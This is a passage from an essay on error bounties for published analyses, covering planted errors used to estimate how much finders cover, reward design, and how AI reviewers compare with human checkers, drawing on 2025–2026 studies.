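Suppose the organiser plants 20 easy errors in the 100-error example. Five finders would report about 18 of them, which implies 90% coverage. They would also find 64 of the 100 real errors, so the organiser would estimate a total of 71. If 12 of the planted errors were easy and eight were hard, the finders would report about 13, and the estimate would be close to 100. But the organiser can't match the real mix of easy and hard errors without knowing what it is.

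Even if the planted errors match the real ones perfectly, the estimate is still very uncertain. If finders report 13 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the share of errors they find runs from about 43% to 82%. If they also find 64 real errors, that interval means the total number of real errors could be anywhere from 78 to 148.

The organiser can at least plant several kinds of error and measure coverage for each. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this to test AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts. The researchers changed numbers to contradict the results, reversed conclusions, and strengthened claims, for example from "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". For an analysis, the organiser could also plant omissions by deleting important facts. If people find nine of ten wrong numbers but only one of ten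 omissions, the average coverage of 50% would hide how many omissions they miss.

### One planted error can attract finders

Gersbach and colleagues propose planting a bug for a different purpose, to encourage more people to search. In their model, people might not look for a real bug because it might not exist. They can be sure that a planted one does, so adding a reward for it can persuade more of them to look, and they may also find the real bug.

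In their example, two people decide whether to search for a bug that has a 50% chance of existing. A searcher has a 50% chance of noticing it if it exists, and finding it is worth 2 to the organiser, who can offer at most 0.5 in rewards. Without a planted bug, each person searches with a probability of about 12%, and the organiser's expected payoff after paying rewards is 0.088. If the organiser uses part of the money to reward a planted bug that every searcher will notice, the probability rises to 22% and the payoff to 0.111. (The two rewards printed in the example are slightly off, and would give about 0.109. Offering about 0.34 for the real bug and 0.16 for the planted one gives the full 0.111.)

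The planted bug helps here only because the budget is small. If the organiser could offer at least 0.94 for the real bug, it could attract the best amount of searching without planting anything. The extra searching also raises expected payments from about 0.03 to 0.10.

An organiser who plants errors only to attract people needs just one, and the easiest error to find attracts them at the lowest cost. But everyone who searches will find that error whether or not they find anything else, so it is useless for measuring coverage. An organiser who wants both more finders and an estimate of coverage needs different planted errors for each.

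The organiser can also use an easy planted error to estimate how many people are searching. If 90% of searchers would notice it and 18 people report it, about 20 people searched. If nobody reports it, probably nobody is looking. But the organiser has to reward every report of that error, or people who expect others to report it first won't send one.

Gersbach and colleagues also suggest using planted errors to decide which reports to check first. Suppose a quarter of the people sending reports are careful. If 90% of the careful people and 10% of the others find the planted error, 75% of those who report it are careful. The organiser can start with the other reports from people who found it, but shouldn't reject everyone else's. Chris Rudge, who spotted the invented book cited in Deloitte's report, might easily have missed a planted arithmetic error.

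Before the bounty opens, the organiser should publish a cryptographic commitment to a list of the planted errors. The commitment lets the organiser prove later that these errors existed, even if nobody found them. It also stops the organiser from claiming that an embarrassing real mistake, such as citing a book that doesn't exist, was planted. A notary could hold the list instead, which would be easier for most people to understand.

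### The trouble with publishing falsehoods

If the organiser plants a false figure in a published pension forecast, a minister might use it before the bounty ends, whereas a bug planted in test software may harm nobody. Journalists and AI systems may repeat the figure, and later corrections won't reach everyone who saw it. Warning readers that the document contains 20 deliberate errors is more honest, but then they don't know which figures to trust.

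The organiser can more safely plant errors in a private copy and ask paid checkers to search it before publication. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a similar test of an AI checker. The researchers put deliberate mistakes into a separate version of the data they had extracted for a review of published evidence, so the test did not mislead the review's readers. The AI found one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages, but none of the 40 misplaced entries.

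The organiser could also give checkers an early draft containing real mistakes by the AI system that staff have since corrected. These mistakes should resemble the remaining errors more closely than invented ones would. But staff have already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the errors still in the text, and the organiser would then overestimate the share of errors that checkers find.

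Both methods measure how well the paid checkers search, and an open crowd may do better or worse. If the organiser only wants to attract that crowd, it can offer a small prize for answering questions that require reading the whole analysis, which avoids using falsehoods. Someone could get an AI system to answer the questions, so correct answers would be weaker evidence of a careful search.

### What an unclaimed reward measures

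In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using rewards to measure software security. If a company offers $10,000 for a new flaw and nobody claims it, finding one presumably costs more than $10,000. The company can raise the reward until somebody claims it, then use that price to compare its product with others.

Suppose searching an analysis costs $400, the reward is $100 per error, and a search has a 50% chance of finding each easy error and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. If well-informed people decide not to search, they must expect to find fewer than four unreported errors on average. That could mean fewer than eight easy errors remain, or fewer than 80 hard ones. If a reward of $2,000 also goes unclaimed, they must expect to find fewer than 0.2, which rules out even one easy error but still allows three hard ones. An unclaimed reward therefore shows that the next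 error is expensive to find, but it doesn't show that few errors remain.

Even that conclusion depends on people knowing about the reward, trusting the organiser to pay, and having a realistic idea of what they would find. Garrett Lisi's forgotten $100 offer met none of these conditions well. A rising reward also encourages people to delay reporting errors, so the final price may partly reflect how long they were willing to wait.

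When the reward is high enough to attract people but they find nothing, the number of searches matters more than the amount on offer. If $k$ people search independently and none of them reports an error, the organiser can be about 95% sure that they would have found any particular error with a findability above roughly

$$\frac{3}{k}.$$

Twenty unsuccessful searches are good evidence against errors that at least 15% of searchers would notice. For similar evidence against an error that only one searcher in 200 would notice, the organiser would need about 600 people to search and find nothing. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that flaws in well-known open-source software have gone undiscovered for decades, even though anyone could read the code.

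## What do paid outsiders add when AI systems can check too?

An organiser who can't find 600 people to search an analysis could run an AI checker 600 times. Skepthical, an AI reviewer for scientific papers, costs $2.41 per paper, so 600 runs on one paper would cost about $1,450. Those runs wouldn't match 600 independent searches, because an AI system tends to miss many of the same errors each time. But even one run can find most of the errors that researchers plant in a paper, so the organiser needs to know what outsiders would find after an AI check.

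### How many errors AI systems find

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected citations, numbers, mathematics or the general text. The researchers gave the altered papers and clean copies to 12 AI reviewers, including Skepthical, which they had built. The table shows six of the results. A complaint about a clean copy counts as a false alarm if AI judges found the complaint clearly wrong.

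| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Complaints that were false alarms (astrophysics / machine learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% | 3% / 13% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61% | 73% | 4% / 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% | 5% / 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% | 6% / 23% |
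| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 12% | 11% | 7% / 4% |

With detailed instructions, Gemini found three to five times as many errors as when the researchers simply asked for a referee's report. An organiser who gets a short list of complaints from a one-sentence chatbot prompt has therefore learned little about the analysis.

Citation errors were the hardest to find. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical has to open the cited papers, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded them but never did. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 58% of the citation errors without opening any sources, probably because their training covered that literature better. A report on a city's buses probably resembles the astrophysics papers more, so the organiser should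 make the AI system open every source.

AI systems also miss errors in legal citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the hardest errors to catch were citations to the right case but the wrong passage. Depending on the model, AI systems caught 37% to 61% of these in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. No model combined a high catch rate with few false alarms.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of an analysis's 1,000 references are invented, and a checker catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the real ones. It then flags 67 references, 49 of which are real. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that when 2% of references are invented, more than 19 in 20 flags from some checkers would be false alarms.

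A test with planted errors can hide how often a tool raises false alarms. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that caught 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. But when its developers ran the full tool on real papers, another AI model judged only 14% of its top 379 findings to be right and 60% to be wrong. Most of the false alarms came from searches that failed to match real references.

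In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them for *In defense of astrophysics*. The first complaint was about a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's correction relied heavily on a measurement method that astrophysicists generally avoid using alone. Torrey checked too few complaints to show how many of the 872 are wrong, but an organiser shouldn't publish such a list without asking an expert.

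AI systems may also be better at finding planted errors than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system that invents errors may choose the kind that other AI systems notice most easily. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI to plant their errors too.

### What has changed since SPOT

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, or a retraction notice had confirmed it. The best AI system at the time found 21.1% of the errors.

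A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. Google's tool, which splits a paper into parts and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

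Not all of that rise is due to better AI. The Google researchers accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original graders were stricter. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the retractions. But AI now finds over half of these errors in a single attempt, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what it can do today.

The SPOT test didn't count false alarms, but Google surveyed authors who had used an earlier version of the tool before submitting papers to two conferences. Over 90% found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can put up with inaccurate feedback because they know their papers well enough to dismiss it quickly, while an organiser who didn't write the analysis will take longer to do so.

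### Teams with and without ChatGPT

The Institute for Replication, which rechecks published social science, compared people and AI directly in 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for errors in its data and code, and suggest further tests. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the study, code or data themselves.

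| Team | Reproduced the results | Minor errors found | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.69 | 0.23 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams assisted by ChatGPT, and more than seven times as many as teams led by it. Major errors were those that could affect the study's claims. The differences in minor errors could easily have been due to chance. The teams led by ChatGPT didn't report significantly more false errors than the others, so their main problem was missing real ones.

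Surprisingly, teams with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors than teams without it. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less responsible for the work when they could pass part of it to an AI system. Every participant became a co-author regardless of how well their team did, so nobody had a financial reason to double-check ChatGPT's answers. A bounty might have made participants more careful.

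The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, so the 37% is surely out of date, but the institute doesn't appear to have published a later round. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats CORE-Bench, an established test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, as largely solved. But reproducing a result means getting the original code to give the same numbers, and an agent can do that without noticing that the code drops half the sample.

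### When AI systems make the same mistake

An organiser's AI checker may be the same model that wrote the analysis, or one trained on much the same text. If many web pages give the wrong year for a change in pension law, the writing model may repeat it, and a checking model that learned from the same pages may accept it without looking it up. The two models can also misread a source in the same way, so the checker may miss an error even when it opens the source.

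*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

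AI models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their mistakes, so the problem may persist as models improve.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges agreed so often in their errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of votes has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth about

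$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For nine votes to be worth two, $\rho$ has to be about 0.44. With that correlation, 46 votes are worth 2.2, and no number of votes is worth more than 2.3. Finding errors in a long document isn't the same as voting on an answer, but a crowd of finders who all paste the analysis into the same few chatbots could have a similar problem. The organiser would see 46 names and get little more than two opinions.

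Two AI systems that work in different ways catch more errors than the same check run twice. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no correlation between which citation errors Skepthical and Claude Code caught in the astrophysics papers, even though both use Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical caught 47% of these errors and Claude Code 27%, so together they would catch about 61% if their results were independent. For errors in numbers, the two would catch about 98% together. An organiser with money for two AI checks should therefore have one system open every source and another write code to redo the calculations.

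### Run the AI check first

Skepthical found about 2.8 planted errors in each altered astrophysics paper at $2.41 a paper, so each planted error it found cost about 87 cents. It also made about seven complaints about each clean paper, so someone checking an altered paper would have to go through about ten complaints to confirm the 2.8 planted errors. The table compares this with a bounty that pays MiroMind's rate of $100 per error. It assumes each check costs $20, and uses both Skepthical's share of valid reports and the 15% from curl's better years.

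| Method | Price per confirmed error | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, 28% valid | $0.87 | $71 | $72 |
| $100 bounty, 28% valid | $100 | $71 | $171 |
| $100 bounty, 15% valid | $100 | $133 | $233 |

This calculation is unfavorable to Skepthical because it counts the other seven complaints as worthless, although the judges found few of them clearly false. If they were all real errors, the cost would fall to about $20 per error. Either way, running the AI system costs almost nothing compared with paying people to check its output.

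Finding major errors in data and code takes much more human work. If members of Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams had worked the full seven hours at $50 an hour, each major error would have cost about $575. An organiser shouldn't pay outsiders that much for errors that an AI system would have found for a dollar.

If the organiser doesn't run an AI check, somebody else probably will, and will claim the rewards. Suppose an AI check would find 54 of the 60 easy errors and ten of the 40 hard ones in the analysis. The organiser could run it on a 100-page analysis for about $19. If a stranger runs it instead, the organiser pays $6,400 for the same 64 errors, at $100 per error. The organiser has to check the complaints in both cases.

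An AI check also makes the bounty less attractive to people. Only six easy errors and 30 hard ones remain, so someone who spends a day searching can expect to notice 4.5 errors instead of 32. If a day's work is worth $400, the smallest reward that will attract anyone rises from $12.50 to about $89:

| | Before the AI check | After the AI check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the analysis | 100 | 36 |
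| Errors one finder expects to notice | 32 | 4.5 |
| Smallest reward that attracts anyone | $12.50 | $89 |
| Expected finders at $100 per error | 22 | 0.7 |
| Reward needed for 20 finders | $94 | $320 |

At $100 per error, there is now about a 50% chance that nobody searches. Raising the reward to $320 brings back 20 finders, who would find about 25 of the 36 remaining errors. This would cost about $8,000, the same as 20 finders would have cost before the AI check. But if the organiser offered $320 without running its own check first, outsiders with AI systems could claim another $20,500 for the 64 errors that the check would have found.

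People with cheap AI systems can claim the rewards for easy errors within an hour, leaving the hard errors to others who no longer have enough reason to look. The organiser may as well find the easy errors itself and put the savings into a higher reward for the hard ones.

Better models will come out while the bounty is open, and each may find errors that the last one missed. The organiser should rerun its check with each new model, or finders will do it first. It should also publish the AI's complaints, including those it rejected, and pay the full reward to anyone who shows that a rejected complaint was right. Finders would then know what not to send, and the organiser couldn't save money by dismissing the AI's complaints without reading them.

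### What outsiders have that a model lacks

Some errors can be found only with evidence that AI systems don't have access to. For example, an analysis of a hospital merger may assume that moving a ward takes two months, while a hospital manager has records of a move that took eight. If the hospital has never published those records, no AI system can use them, however capable it is. The organiser may have trouble confirming the error for the same reason, so it needs a way to review confidential evidence without publishing it.

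Other knowledge is public but hard to apply. Torrey knew which measurement method other astrophysicists distrust, and Chris Rudge knew what a colleague would and wouldn't have written. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions that AI reviewers of student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers also found bugs in code and mistakes in data preparation that human reviewers hadn't raised, and the two groups' comments overlapped little.

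Experts also differ from one another more than AI models do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the weaknesses that AI models and experts saw in cancer research papers. The models tended to raise similar points, while the experts generally raised different, complementary ones. A third expert may therefore add more than a third AI model, though at a far higher cost.

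Outsiders are also independent of the organiser. An organiser chooses the AI system, writes its instructions and decides which complaints to act on, so it can suppress an embarrassing one. An outsider can go to the press, as Rudge did. Better AI won't provide that independence by itself, but critics can now run the same systems and publish what they find.

### Is the human advantage shrinking?

There is good evidence that outsiders' advantage is already disappearing. *Large language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies* (Gomenyuk, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a test of 15 models on clinical papers containing 14 types of error. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, while human reviewers had found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. The models took between 1.4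 and 16.3 minutes.

The human figure of 27% comes from an earlier experiment with 607 peer reviewers, who weren't competing for a reward. The article gives no false-alarm rate, so a model that flagged everything could also have scored well. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that human reviewers typically find only a quarter to a third of planted errors, so 27% isn't unusually low. For errors of this kind, an organiser choosing between one ordinary reviewer and one good AI system should probably choose the AI system.

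AI can also check work with few false alarms, at least in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used it to check a few dozen published papers in his own field. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five had real mistakes. He had co-written one of them and had suspected for some time that it contained a mistake, but hadn't found it. Unlike a proof, though, a recommendation to merge two hospitals doesn't contain most of what a reader needs to check it.

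I expect outsiders to lose most of their advantage in checking arithmetic, logic and public citations within a year or two, if they haven't already. They should keep it longer where the evidence is unpublished or the organiser doesn't want to find the errors. An organiser can test this by having the newest model check all of its own analyses in which outsiders reported errors that the AI check missed, without telling the model where those errors are. If the model finds nearly all of them, the organiser should spend less on an open bounty and more on reaching the few people who have their own records.
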